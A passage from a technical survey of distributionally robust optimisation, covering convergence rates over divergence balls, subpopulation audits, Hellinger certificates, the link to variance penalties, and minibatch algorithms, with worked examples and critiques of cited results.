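The bound does not include the number of parameters. A model that ignores its training data has $I=0$ and no expected gap. But the bound falls below 0.1 only if the predictions reveal at most about 0.0006 bits per pair, out of a possible 1 bit, and a network that has memorised its training set reveals much more. The information is also hard to measure. For a vision transformer trained on photographs of faces, Futami and Fujisawa could only estimate it from repeated training runs, and for CVaR the resulting figure was far above the gap they observed. They did not test the transformer with a chi-squared ball.

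### Rare events and the speed of convergence

In Theorem 2, how fast the error shrinks with the sample size $n$ depends on the divergence. For chi-squared ($k=2$) and every larger $k$, the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ apart from a logarithmic factor, so halving it takes about four times as many examples. At $k=1.5$ it shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$, and halving it takes eight times as many. At $k=1.2$ it shrinks like $n^{-1/6}$, and halving it takes 64 times as many. The exponent goes to zero as $k$ approaches 1, which is the KL case, and the theorem does not cover KL.

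This slowdown affects every estimator, so a better proof could not remove it. Suppose one classifier never fails under $P$ and another fails with probability $1/n$. About 37% of the time, a sample of $n$ examples contains no failure of the second classifier, and an estimator then gives both classifiers the same estimate. That estimate must be wrong for at least one of them, because their worst-case errors differ. With 10,000 examples and radius 1, the first classifier's worst-case error is zero, while the second's is 1.4% for chi-squared, 4.0% for $k=1.5$ and 15.5% for KL.

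Duchi and Namkoong formalise this argument by proving lower bounds with losses that are either 0 or $M$. For every estimation method, some distribution of this kind gives an average error of at least a constant times $n^{-1/\max(k_*,2)}$, the same power of $n$ as in Theorem 2. They prove the same rate for training with a linear loss, so finding a model with low worst-case loss is no easier, as measured by this rate, than estimating the worst-case loss of a given model. The constants differ greatly, however. For chi-squared at radius 1 and a million examples, the lower bound is 0.00006 and the slack in Theorem 2 is 0.43, nearly 7,000 times as large.

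These results allow the hardest distribution to change with the sample size. If $P$ stays fixed while the sample grows, even a rare failure eventually shows up many times. Duchi and Namkoong prove that the worst-case loss on the sample then converges to the worst-case loss on $P$. For chi-squared, the loss needs only finite variance and can be unbounded. They also prove (Theorem 11) that, for every $k>1$, the parameters of the robust model are approximately normally distributed around the best parameters, with an error of order $1/\sqrt n$, so a modeller can compute a confidence region.

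That region is for the best parameters, not the worst-case loss. The theorem also requires the best parameters to be unique, which rules out ordinary neural networks, since swapping two hidden units changes the parameters but not the predictions. It gives no sample size at which the approximation becomes good. If the worst case depends on a failure with probability one in a million, a sample of 100,000 will probably contain no such failure, and a confidence region computed from that sample will not account for it.

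### Auditing subpopulations on held-out data

Testing a finished model on held-out data avoids many of these difficulties. The model is then fixed, so the covering number drops out, however large the model is. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) develops this approach for CVaR, the average loss on the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the data.

The auditor chooses attributes $Z$ that may define a subpopulation, such as age, region or prompt length, and then finds the worst average loss over all subpopulations that make up at least $\alpha$ of the data and differ from the rest only in their mix of $Z$. This removes some of the noise that inflates CVaR on individual examples. Suppose a classifier errs on a random tenth of cases, whatever the value of $Z$. The worst tenth of individual cases has an error of 100%, but no subpopulation defined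 by $Z$ has an expected error above 10%. An auditor who does not want to choose $\alpha$ can instead set the highest acceptable loss and report the smallest $\alpha$ at which the worst average loss stays within that limit.

Li and colleagues cannot observe the expected loss at a given $Z$ directly, so they fit a second model to predict it from part of the held-out data. On the rest, they average the highest predicted losses and add a correction for the prediction errors. The result is essentially the measured loss on the fraction $\alpha$ of examples that the second model ranks as worst. They then swap the roles of the parts and average the results. If the second model's predictions converge faster than $n^{-1/3}$, the method gives a confidence interval that is exact in large samples.

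The ranking is the audit's weak point, because the examples ranked worst form only one subpopulation of size $\alpha$, and its true loss cannot exceed that of the worst such subpopulation. If the second model misses whatever drives the errors, the audit will tend to make the audited model look safer than it is. Li and colleagues also prove a finite-sample bound that depends on the second model's prediction error rather than its size, so the second model can be a deep network. One term in this bound shrinks only like $n^{-1/4}$, and the whole bound is proportional to $1/\alpha$. With five folds, 10,000 examples, $\alpha=5\%$ and a 5% chance of failure, that term is about ten times the highest possible loss, times an unspecified constant. So in practice an auditor would use the large-sample interval.

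In one test, they used data from 4,788 patients to audit four models that predict the dose of warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose can vary tenfold between patients. They set $\alpha$ as low as 5%, the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over. At that size, the worst-case loss was up to six times the average loss for all four models. Linear regression did about as well as the more complex models at every size they tried, so its simplicity is a reason to prefer it.

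Their other test was to predict which of 62 types of land use a satellite image showed. They audited four neural networks on 11,483 images taken up to 2013, then compared them on images from 2016 to 2018. One of the four, CLIP WiSE-FT, builds on a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. The others started from networks trained on ImageNet, a much smaller collection of labelled photographs.

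| Model | Loss, earlier images | Loss, later images | Loss, later images from Africa | Accuracy, later images from Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 2.78 | 2.84 | 3.08 | 38% |
| DenseNet, ordinary training | 2.78 | 3.50 | 5.41 | 33% |
| DenseNet, invariant risk | 2.44 | 2.94 | 4.46 | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 3.55 | 5.61 | 31% |

All four models were around 60% accurate on the earlier images. Average loss on those images would have ranked first the DenseNet trained with invariant risk minimisation, a method that penalises features whose best use differs between settings. The audit ranked CLIP WiSE-FT first, more clearly for smaller subpopulations, and that model did perform best on the later images. This is encouraging, but it is one comparison of four models. The audit's guarantee does not explain the result, because images from 2016 to 2018 are not a subpopulation of images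 from before 2014. In Africa, the models differed much less in accuracy than in loss, so CLIP's advantage may be partly that it was less confident when wrong.

### Certificates for models of any size

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, bound the loss over a ball around $P$ itself and use the sample only to estimate the numbers in the bound. They measure shifts by the Hellinger distance, an f-divergence that runs from 0 to 1:

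$$H(P,Q)^2=1-\int\sqrt{p(x)\,q(x)}\,dx.$$

One upper limit on the worst-case loss applies to any bounded loss and depends on the loss's mean and variance under $P$, its highest possible value and the radius of the ball. It requires no knowledge of the model's internals. The derivation uses the square root of each density as a vector of length 1, so two distributions are close when the angle between their vectors is small.

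For classification error, their formula simplifies to adding two angles. Write the error under $P$ as $\sin^2\varphi$, and let $\vartheta$ be the angle whose cosine is $1-H^2$, where $H$ is the radius. The highest error over the ball is

$$\sin^2(\varphi+\vartheta)$$

until the angles add up to 90 degrees, at which point it is 100%. A classifier with a 5% error can reach 12.9% at a Hellinger distance of 0.1 and 23.8% at 0.2. The shift in the running example has a Hellinger distance of 0.325, where the limit is 40.4%. The chi-squared ball that just contains the same shift gives 34.1%.

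The difference is much bigger for rare failures. At the same two radii, a failure probability of one in a million can rise to 0.13% in the chi-squared ball and to 20% in the Hellinger ball. This is because the Hellinger ball, unlike the chi-squared ball, includes distributions that put probability on inputs that never occur under $P$. They can put up to a fifth of their probability on such inputs, and the certificate must cover the case where the model fails on all of them.

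Weber and colleagues computed certificates that hold with 99% confidence for image classifiers on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and for language classifiers on Yelp reviews and SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. They describe the certificate for their ImageNet model, the full-size network EfficientNet-B7, as the first informative one at that scale. They also drew 100,000 random changes in the mix of classes for CIFAR-10 and Yelp, including some with classes that the model had never seen. The measured losses stayed well below the certified bounds. They attribute the gap partly to the random draws, which are unlikely to hit the worst case, and partly to the divergence ball, which also covers shifts that change more than the mix of classes.

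In another experiment the certificate was close to the measured error. The training images were handwritten digits, 0 to 4 in green and 5 to 9 in red, and the classifier learned to separate the two groups by colour. The test images had the colours swapped. If a tenth of later images have swapped colours, the Hellinger distance from the training distribution is 0.227. The certificate for a classifier with no errors under $P$ is then exactly 10%, which is also the error of a classifier that gets every swapped image wrong. No chi-squared ball around the training distribution contains this shift.

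Weber and colleagues could calculate that distance because they had built the shift themselves. With real data, they say, estimating the Hellinger distance between two distributions from samples is still largely an open problem. A user with a valid certificate may therefore not know whether the new data fall within its radius.

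## Small balls around the sample as a variance penalty

Training on the worst-case loss over a ball of radius $\rho/n$ around the sample amounts to minimising the average loss plus a penalty on the spread of the losses. This penalty is a regulariser, an extra term meant to discourage models that fit the sample by chance.

### The size of the penalty

The formula that gives the worst-case loss from a mean and a standard deviation applies to a sample as well as to $P$. Write $\bar\ell$ and $s^2$ for the mean and variance of a model's losses on the $n$ training examples. At radius $\rho/n$,

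$$\mathcal{R}_{\rho/n}(\theta;\widehat{P}_n)=\bar\ell+\sqrt{\frac{2\rho\,s^2}{n}},$$

as long as the worst-case weights it implies are all non-negative. Since $s/\sqrt n$ is the standard error of the average loss, the penalty is $\sqrt{2\rho}$ standard errors, which is one at $\rho=0.5$ and 1.96 at $\rho=1.92$. In the running example (a loss of 1.0 on a tenth of the data and 0.1 on the rest), a sample of 1,000 and $\rho=1.92$ give a worst-case loss of 0.207, against an average of 0.19. With 100,000 examples the gap is only 0.0017.

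The formula fails only if too few examples have low losses. When the losses take two values, it is exact if at least about $2\rho$ examples have the lower one, or four examples at $\rho=1.92$. When it fails, its value is slightly too high. In Theorem 1 of their paper on variance regularisation, Duchi and Namkoong prove that the error is at most $2M\rho/n$ for losses between 0 and $M$, so it shrinks faster than the penalty. They also prove that the formula is exact with high probability in large samples. For losses between 0 and 1, the theorem as printed requires $n\ge44/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the loss on $P$, but the proof uses $44\rho/\sigma^2$, so a larger $\rho$ needs a larger sample.

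### Why not penalise the variance directly?

Known bounds limit the expected loss on $P$ to the sample average plus a multiple of the standard error, with a remainder of order $1/n$. In 2009, Maurer and Pontil proposed minimising that sum directly. This can be hard to compute because the standard deviation of a convex loss is often not convex. Convex objectives are much easier to minimise, since every local minimum is a global one.

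Duchi and Namkoong illustrate this with the loss $|\theta-X|$, where $X$ is equally likely to be $-2$, $-1$, 0, 1 or 2. The standard deviation of the loss is 0.75 at $\theta=0$, falls to 0.71 at $\theta=\pm 0.25$, then rises to 1.41 at $\theta=\pm 2$ and is constant beyond that. An algorithm that follows the slope downhill may therefore stop in either dip, or make no progress if it starts beyond $\pm 2$. The worst-case loss avoids both problems because it is convex. For each fixed set of non-negative weights, the weighted average of convex losses is convex, and so is the maximum of these averages.

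Where the formula is exact, the two objectives are equal, so the variance-penalised one must also be convex. In the five-value example, the average loss plus the penalty has a bump at 0 only if $\sqrt{2\rho/n}$ exceeds 0.62, the same threshold above which the worst-case weights at $\theta=0$ would turn negative. At $\rho=1.92$ this happens only with fewer than ten examples. For small $\rho$ and large $n$, the robust objective may differ little from the direct penalty, but a modeller can rely on the robust objective being convex without checking.

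Daunas, Esnaola and colleagues (2026) study a method with a similar name in *Empirical Risk Minimization with f-Divergence Regularization*, but they apply the divergence to a probability distribution over models, not over data. They minimise the average training loss of a model drawn from this distribution, plus $\lambda$ times the distribution's divergence from a reference distribution. With the KL divergence, a model with training loss $L$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{-L/\lambda}$ times its reference weight. Higher losses therefore reduce a model's weight, whereas DRO gives more weight to examples with higher losses. They prove that, for strictly convex $f$ and under mild conditions on the losses, penalising the divergence gives the same unique solution as imposing a matching limit on it. Whatever the data, this solution gives positive weight to exactly the models that the reference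 distribution allows. These results are about choosing a prior over models and don't bound the loss of a model trained with DRO.

### A limit on the loss under P

Theorem 3 of Duchi and Namkoong turns the penalty into a certificate for every model in a class at once. Let the losses span a range of at most $M$, and let $N$ be the covering number of the class, for matching losses on any $2n$ examples to within $\varepsilon$. If $t\ge\log12$, $\rho\ge9t$ and $n\ge8M^2/t$, then with probability at least $1-2(3N+1)e^{-t}$ every model satisfies

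$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;X)]\le\mathcal{R}_{\rho/n}(\theta;\widehat{P}_n)+\frac{11}{3}\frac{M\rho}{n}+\left(2+4\sqrt{\frac{2t}{n}}\right)\varepsilon.$$

The proof works even when the ball does not contain $P$, as is always the case for continuous data. It starts from Maurer and Pontil's bound, which says that the expected loss is at most the sample average plus $3\sqrt{2ts^2/n}$, $15Mt/n$ and the $\varepsilon$ term. Because $\rho\ge9t$, the square-root term is at most $\sqrt{2\rho s^2/n}$. Replacing the sample average plus $\sqrt{2\rho s^2/n}$ with the worst-case loss adds at most $2M\rho/n$ to the bound. The term $15Mt/n$ is at most $\tfrac53M\rho/n$, so these two terms add up to at most $\tfrac{11}{3}M\rho/n$.

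For a single model fixed in advance, 10,000 examples and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem requires $\rho=45.7$, which makes the penalty 9.6 standard errors. With the losses of the running example, the certificate bounds the expected loss by 0.231. This is 0.041 above the sample average, about nine times the margin of an ordinary one-sided 95% confidence limit.

For a trained model, the bound depends on the number of parameters. Suppose there are a million examples, losses between 0 and 1, and a covering number of about $n^d$ for $d$ parameters at $\varepsilon=1/n$. With ten parameters, $\rho$ is about 1,290 and the slack is 0.005, on top of a penalty of 0.05 standard deviations. This bound is useful, whereas the corresponding bound for a fixed radius of 1 was 7.5. But with a million parameters, the radius $\rho/n$ would have to be 124 and the slack would be 456, so the bound is uninformative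 for a network of that size unless a much smaller covering number applies.

The certificate applies only to loss on $P$ itself. If the high-loss group later grows to half of the data, the limit of 0.231 no longer applies and the expected loss rises to 0.55.

### Choosing the radius as a confidence level

The certificate's $\rho$ is large because the certificate must hold for every sample size and every bounded loss. In large samples, a much smaller ball gives the right confidence level. This follows from empirical likelihood, a method Art Owen developed for building confidence intervals without assuming a form for $P$. The method keeps a candidate value for a mean if some reweighting of the sample has that mean and makes the data likely enough. The values it keeps are the range of means over a divergence ball with $f(t)=-2\log t$. Duchi and colleagues extended the theory to other smooth divergences.

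Their main result is that, if only one model in the class achieves the lowest expected loss on $P$, the lowest worst-case loss is an upper confidence limit for that expected loss. The radius depends on a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, however many parameters the model has. For a one-sided 95% limit, $\rho$ is 2.71 in their convention and 1.35 with the factor of one half. The modeller doesn't need to estimate a variance, and the interval never includes negative values if the losses are non-negative.

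Both assumptions behind this result matter. If ten models tie for the lowest loss and their losses are uncorrelated, an upper limit calibrated to hold 97.5% of the time holds only about 78% of the time, because it has to hold for all ten. The ball is also too small if the data are a time series with positively correlated successive losses. If the correlation doubles the variance of the average loss, a nominal 95% interval contains the true value only 83% of the time. Duchi and colleagues correct for this by splitting the series into blocks and measuring how much the results vary between them.

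Lam (2016), in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, shows how much wider the interval for the expected loss becomes when the ball must contain $P$. He simulated a shop that orders a fixed stock for random demand, with 30 observations and demand restricted to $k$ possible values. For the ball to contain $P$ 95% of the time, its radius is set from a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. With ten or more values, the resulting interval contained the true expected loss in all 1,000 simulations, so it was much too wide. When the radius was set with one degree of freedom instead, coverage was close to the 95% target, at 94.4% for ten values and 95.4% for fifteen. For ten values, the larger ball has 4.4 times the radius and gives an interval about twice as wide.

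Training requires a limit that holds for all candidate models at once, and one degree of freedom may then be too few. Lam measures the error in each model's average loss in standard errors, squares it, and sets the radius from the distribution of the maximum over all models. The radius then depends on how strongly the models' losses vary together, rather than on the number of possible data values.

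### When the low-variance model is the best one

The second half of Theorem 3 compares the robustly trained model $\hat\theta$ with the others in its class:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\hat\theta;X)]\le\inf_\theta\left\{\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;X)]+2\sqrt{\frac{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell(\theta;X))}{n}}\right\}+\frac{19M\rho}{3n}+\left(2+4\sqrt{\frac{2t}{n}}\right)\varepsilon.$$

If the best model also has very low variance, the expected loss of robust training exceeds the best model's by an amount of order $\rho/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. Standard bounds for ordinary training replace the variance with $M$ times the expected loss, which can be much larger. Duchi and Namkoong also construct a case in which ordinary training provably does badly, because comparing two upper bounds does not prove that one method does better.

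The task is to estimate the median of a variable that is 0 with probability $\delta$ and otherwise equally likely to be $-1$ or 1. The loss is $|\theta-X|-|X|$, and the expected loss for $\theta$ between $-1$ and 1 is $\delta|\theta|$. The best $\theta$ is therefore 0, where the loss is zero on every example and has no variance. Ordinary training gives the sample median, which is 1 or $-1$ whenever more than half the sample has that value. With $\delta=1/\sqrt n$ and a large sample size $n$, this happens in about 32% of samples and gives an expected loss of $1/\sqrt n$.

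For robust training with $\rho=3\log n$, the paper bounds the excess loss by $45\log n/n$, with probability at least $1-4/n$. This bound falls below $1/\sqrt n$ only beyond about 326,000 examples. For smaller samples it is uninformative, since no answer between $-1$ and 1 can have an excess loss above $1/\sqrt n$. The constant also appears too small. With the paper's covering number, Theorem 3 requires a $\rho$ nine times as large for that probability, which raises the required sample size to about 52 million examples.

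Robust training does better in this example than the bound guarantees. For positive $\theta$, the loss is $-\theta$ if $X=1$ and $\theta$ otherwise, so the robust objective is $\theta$ times a worst-case mean that does not depend on $\theta$. Robust training therefore gives exactly $\theta=0$ unless the share of 1s, or of $-1$s, exceeds one half by more than $\sqrt{2\rho}$ standard errors. With 100 examples, $\delta=0.1$ and $\rho=1.92$, ordinary training gives a wrong endpoint in about 27% of samples and robust training in about 0.4%.

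The same caution can do harm. In another of their examples, $X$ is 1 with probability $(1+\delta)/2$ and $-1$ otherwise, and the loss is $|\theta-X|$. The best answer is now $\theta=1$, but $\theta=0$ is again the one whose loss has no variance, and its excess loss is $\delta$. Duchi and Namkoong point out that ordinary training sometimes returns $-1$, which has an excess loss of $2\delta$, whereas robust training rarely does. However, ordinary training has the lower average excess loss. With $\delta=1/\sqrt n$ and a large sample, it returns $-1$ about 16% of the time, for an average excess of $0.32\delta$. Robust training with $\rho=1.92$ returns 0 in 83% of samples, and its average excess is $0.83\delta$.

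In both examples $\delta$ shrinks as the sample grows, so that the evidence never becomes decisive. If $\delta$ and $\rho$ stay fixed, both methods almost always find the best answer in a large enough sample.

### The bias it introduces

For smooth losses, the usual cost of the penalty is a systematic error in the parameters. Let $\theta^*$ be the best parameters on $P$, $H$ the Hessian there (the matrix of second derivatives of the expected loss), and $\hat g$ the average gradient of the loss at $\theta^*$ on the sample. Close to $\theta^*$, the penalty formula is exact in large samples. Setting the gradient of the robust objective to zero gives, to first order,

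$$0\approx\hat g+H(\hat\theta-\theta^*)+\sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{n}}\,b,\qquad b=\nabla\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell(\theta^*;X))}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_P(\nabla\ell,\ell)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell)}}.$$

Solving for the error gives

$$\hat\theta-\theta^*\approx-H^{-1}\hat g-\sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{n}}\,H^{-1}b.$$

The first term is the sampling error of ordinary training. The second is a bias that shrinks at the same rate, $1/\sqrt n$, so more data do not make it negligible relative to the first.

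Theorem 10 of Duchi and Namkoong gives the bias, multiplied by $\sqrt n$, as $-\sqrt{2\rho}\,b$. This omits the inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$, which the last step of their proof applies to the first term only. The bias must include $H^{-1}$ because doubling the loss doubles $b$ and halves $H^{-1}$ but leaves the robust solution unchanged. Lam and Wang (2026), in *Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in Data-Driven Optimization*, include the inverse Hessian in their formula for the same ball.

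With the correction, the bias raises the average excess loss by $\rho\,b^\top H^{-1}b/n$. One example is estimating the mean of an exponential distribution with mean 1, using half the squared error as the loss. High losses come mostly from the long right tail, so the worst-case weights pull the estimate upwards by about $\sqrt{\rho/n}$. With 1,000 examples and $\rho=1.92$, the estimate is too high by 0.044 on average, more than its sampling error of 0.032. The average excess loss is $1.46/n$, compared with $0.5/n$ for ordinary training. At $\rho=22.4$, the smallest value that Theorem 3 allows, the average excess loss is about 23 times that of ordinary training in large samples. Choosing the radius to satisfy the certificate may therefore greatly reduce accuracy.

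The bias vanishes if a small change in the parameters does not affect the variance of the loss. This holds in linear regression with squared error and symmetric noise, where the gradient is an odd function of the noise and the loss is an even one, so their covariance is zero. Duchi and Namkoong call this result somewhat surprising, because one might expect a method that emphasises large errors to do worse than least squares when the noise is normal. They also prove that the robust solution keeps the fast convergence of ordinary training when the expected loss curves upwards around its minimum, provided that $\rho$ is at most of order $d\log(n/d)$.

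### What a shrinking radius can gain

Lam and Wang ask when any method of this kind can keep a relative advantage over ordinary training as the sample grows. Their analysis covers DRO, penalties on the parameters, some forms of transfer learning and shrinkage estimators, which they treat as small movements away from the ordinary solution. For smooth problems with a unique minimum, ordinary training has an average excess loss of about $C/n$. A first-order improvement reduces $C$, while a second-order improvement leaves $C$ unchanged and affects only a further term, which under their conditions is of order $1/n^2$.

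They prove that a method whose perturbation shrinks to zero can achieve at most a second-order improvement. This covers every ball of radius $\rho/n$. If the penalty causes a bias, even that gain requires a perturbation of order $1/n$. In a chi-squared ball, the perturbation grows with the square root of the radius, so the radius must be of order $1/n^2$, far below the usual choice. The result does not contradict the median example, whose distribution changes with $n$ and whose loss has no Hessian at the minimum.

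A first-order improvement needs a radius that does not shrink, and it needs two other conditions. The same parameters must be best both for the worst case and on $P$, and the shift that the ball causes in the estimated parameters must be correlated with the sampling error, so that the shift can cancel part of the error. The first condition amounts to knowing something extra about the data, such as that the noise is symmetric. In their analysis of linear regression, a chi-squared ball gives a first-order improvement on least squares for uniform, Laplace and $t$-distributed noise, but not for normal noise. For the absolute error, it gives one for uniform, normal and $t$-distributed noise, but not for Laplace noise. It gives none under either loss for shifted exponential noise, which is asymmetric.

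Some of these gains do not come from robustness. Lam and Wang allow a negative radius, which means minimising the best-case loss over the ball and giving less weight to large errors. With squared error, this suits Laplace noise, because its extreme values are poor evidence about the centre. The positive radius of ordinary DRO works better for uniform noise, whose extremes mark the ends of the range. For estimating the centre of a uniform distribution, a fixed radius of 0.4 makes the worst-case weights proportional to the squared error and cuts the average excess loss by 57% in large samples. A modeller would need to know at least roughly the shape of the noise to choose the right sign.

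### Results in practice

Duchi and Namkoong ran one simulation and two tests on real data. The simulation used the loss $\tfrac12\|\theta-v\|^2+X^\top(\theta-v)$ with 50 parameters, and each coordinate of $X$ was random noise of size $B$. At $\theta=v$ the loss is zero on every example, so the best model's loss again has no variance, and they describe the setting as favourable to their method. Over 1,200 runs with $n=100$ and $B=10$, the mean excess loss was 4.15 for ordinary training and 0.712 for robust training. With $n=1{,}000$, it was 0.419 for ordinary training and practically zero for robust training.

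Two details limit what we can conclude from these numbers. The paper's rule for choosing $\rho$ gives about 650 at $n=100$, so the radius $\rho/n$ is 6.5, which is too large for a small ball. Under the set-up as printed, the mean excess loss of ordinary training should also be $25B^2/n$, or 25 in the first case. The published figures are about a sixth of this formula's value in nearly every setting, so the simulation probably differed from its description.

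The first real task was to predict whether an enzyme of HIV-1 cuts a given protein sequence. The data contain 6,590 sequences, of which 1,360 are positive, with 50,960 features each. They trained on nine tenths of the data and tested on the rest, 50 times, using the logistic loss, a smooth substitute for the error rate. These are the average test results:

| $\rho$ | Radius $\rho/n$ | Logistic loss | Error | Error on positives | Error on negatives |
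|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 0 | 0.171 | 6.4% | 18.8% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 0.017 | 0.176 | 5.9% | 17.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.194 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 3.2% |
| 10,000 | 1.7 | 0.303 | 5.7% | 14.7% | 3.3% |

Errors on the rare positive class fell steadily, while errors on the negatives hardly changed. The test sets had only 659 sequences each, and the authors note that results varied considerably between splits. The robust training loss, which they plotted as an upper confidence bound, overestimated the test loss. Their general result for linear models does not cover these runs, because it requires $\rho$ to be above a multiple of $d\log n$ and below $n$, and the runs have more features than examples.

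The other task was to assign 804,414 Reuters news articles to four categories, using 47,236 word features. They trained on a tenth of the articles at a time and tested on the rest. Economics was the rarest category, with about 15% of the articles. With ordinary training, the model found 67.6% of the economics articles in the test set. This rose to 70.4% at $\rho=1{,}000$, a radius of 0.012, and to 76.8% at $\rho=100{,}000$, a radius of 1.2. Of the articles the model labelled as economics, the share labelled correctly fell from 89.0% to 87.8% and then 86.6%. At $\rho=1{,}000{,}000$ that share dropped to 74.8%, and the results across all four categories also got worse.

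In both tasks, the average logistic loss on test data rose with $\rho$. The variance theory is meant to improve this loss, so the theory does not explain the lower error rates, and Duchi and Namkoong say they cannot explain the difference in the HIV data. The largest improvements on rare classes also came at radii above 1, where the ball is no longer small. A simpler explanation is that robust training gives more weight to the rare classes because their losses are higher. Giving those classes more weight by hand, or lowering the threshold for a positive prediction, might have had a similar effect, but the paper compares robust training only with ordinary training and, for the HIV data, with limits on the size of the parameters.

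## Minimising the worst-case loss, and when this changes nothing

Robust training uses the same gradients as ordinary training but weights them unequally. Each step takes more computation, because the weight of one example depends on the losses of all the others. Under some conditions, the robust model still makes the same predictions as the ordinary one.

### One training step

Suppose four examples have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0 under the current model. Ordinary training gives each a weight of 0.25, so their average loss is 0.65. Robust training first finds the weights in the ball that give the highest weighted loss. For a chi-squared ball of radius 0.1 around the equal weights, the straight-line formula for the density ratio, $1+\sqrt{2\rho}\,(\ell_i-\bar\ell)/s$, applies, and each example's weight is a quarter of its ratio. The standard deviation $s$ is 0.783, which gives weights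 of 0.171, 0.186, 0.200 and 0.443 and a weighted loss of 1.00. The algorithm then multiplies each example's gradient by its weight, sums the results and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. The fourth example counts 1.77 times as much as in ordinary training, and the first 0.69 times.

The worst-case weights change with the parameters, but the gradient step can ignore this dependence. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient of the maximum equals the gradient computed with the maximising weights held fixed, provided that those weights are unique.

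The straight-line formula works for this batch up to a radius of 1.01, where the weight of the first example reaches zero. Beyond that, the algorithm must find the threshold on the loss, which takes $O(n\log n)$ time for $n$ examples. At radius 1.5 the fourth example has all the weight, and a larger ball changes nothing. For a KL ball, the weights are proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\gamma}$, and a bisection search finds the $\gamma$ that matches the radius. At radius 0.1 the fourth example gets a weight of 0.456, and the weighted loss is 1.02.

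### Why small batches understate the worst case

Finding the weights takes little compute once the losses are known, but an exact step needs the loss of every training example. Ordinary training avoids this with stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch. The batch gradient is correct on average, so its errors cancel over many steps.

In robust training they do not cancel. The worst-case loss of a batch is on average lower than that of the full training set, for the same reason that a sample understates the worst-case loss on $P$. In the running example (a loss of 1.0 on a tenth of the data and 0.1 on the rest), the worst-case loss at radius 0.889 is 0.55. About 35% of batches of ten contain no high-loss example, so no choice of weights can raise their loss above 0.1. The worst-case loss averages 0.46 over all batches of ten and 0.545 over batches of 100.

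A batch of one example allows only one possible weighting, so robust training with such batches is the same as ordinary training at any radius. Training for more steps doesn't remove the bias, because it leads to the model with the lowest average worst-case loss over batches, which may not be the robust model.

Levy and colleagues prove that, for losses between 0 and $B$ and batches of size $m$, this bias is at most of order $B\sqrt{(1+\rho)\log m/m}$ for a chi-squared ball and $B/\sqrt{\alpha m}$ for CVaR at level $\alpha$. If the method subtracts $\lambda$ times the divergence instead of limiting it, the bias is at most of order $B^2/(\lambda m)$. They show that these rates are the best possible for losses that take only two values, apart from constants and logarithms. When the losses are spread out without large gaps, the bias shrinks like $1/m$ for all three objectives.

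### Cheaper algorithms

The dual formula replaces the maximum over weights with an average over examples, which could avoid the bias. But for a divergence ball it includes a variable for the constraint on the divergence, and the variance of the gradients grows without limit as this variable approaches zero. Namkoong and Duchi report that stochastic gradient descent on the dual failed in extensive simulations, even when they kept the variable above a shrinking bound. They left these simulations out of the paper.

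Their own method treats training as a game between two players. One adjusts the weights on the training examples to raise the loss, and the other adjusts the parameters to lower it. At each step the algorithm draws one example with probability equal to its current weight, and the parameter player takes an ordinary gradient step on that example.

The weight player needs all $n$ losses but sees only one, so it estimates them. It divides the observed loss by the probability of drawing that example and sets the other losses to zero, which gives estimates that are correct on average. In the four-example batch, drawing the last example gives an estimate of $2.0/0.443=4.5$ for its loss. This estimate can become huge if the example's weight is tiny, so for the chi-squared ball the algorithm keeps every weight above a fixed fraction of $1/n$.

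Each update changes one weight, but returning the weights to the ball would normally require going through all $n$ of them. Namkoong and Duchi store the weights in a balanced search tree that keeps running sums at each node, so an update takes order $\log n$ time. With a radius of $\rho/n$, the number of steps needed to reach accuracy $\varepsilon$ grows like $(R^2L^2+\rho)/\varepsilon^2$, where $R$ is the size of the parameter space and $L$ bounds the slope of the loss. The bound for ordinary training is the same without the $\rho$.

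The bound for robust training is much weaker when the radius is fixed. With a million examples, a fixed radius of 1 corresponds to $\rho=1{,}000{,}000$, so the number of steps grows with the size of the training set. Levy and colleagues point out that for such radii the guarantee is worse than that of an exact method that uses every example at every step.

Their simplest alternative is to accept the bias and choose batches large enough to make it negligible. They also use multilevel Monte Carlo to correct it. The algorithm picks a batch size at random, with larger sizes less likely, and subtracts the average of the robust gradients on the batch's two halves from the robust gradient on the whole batch. It scales up this difference to offset how rarely it draws that size, then adds it to the gradient from a small batch. On average, the result equals the robust gradient on a batch of the largest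 size. With a smallest batch of 10 and a largest of 10,240, the method uses an average of 110 examples per step.

The variance of this estimate stays under control for CVaR and for a penalty on the divergence, but not for a limit on the divergence. For the chi-squared ball, Levy and colleagues therefore solve a series of penalised problems. They split the possible values of $\lambda$ into ranges whose upper end is twice the lower, find a good model in each and keep the best. This takes on the order of $\rho/\varepsilon^3$ gradient evaluations, compared with $N/\varepsilon^2$ for the exact method on $N$ examples. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it needs fewer evaluations whenever $N$ exceeds $\rho/\varepsilon$. The best known lower bound is of order $\rho/\varepsilon^2$, so a faster method may exist.

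In their experiments the simple method did better than the corrected one. They trained linear classifiers on features that pretrained networks extracted from ImageNet photographs and from 60,000 handwritten digits mixed with 600 typed ones. To get within 2% of the lowest robust loss, full-batch training needed 27 to 36 times as much computation as batches of 50 to 5,000 on ImageNet, and 9 to 16 times as much on the digits. For the penalised version on ImageNet, batches of 5,000 took 16.5 minutes and full batches took 380 minutes. Even batches of ten had little bias, except for the chi-squared ball on the digits. The corrected gradients had no such bias, but they varied so much that they made training much slower.

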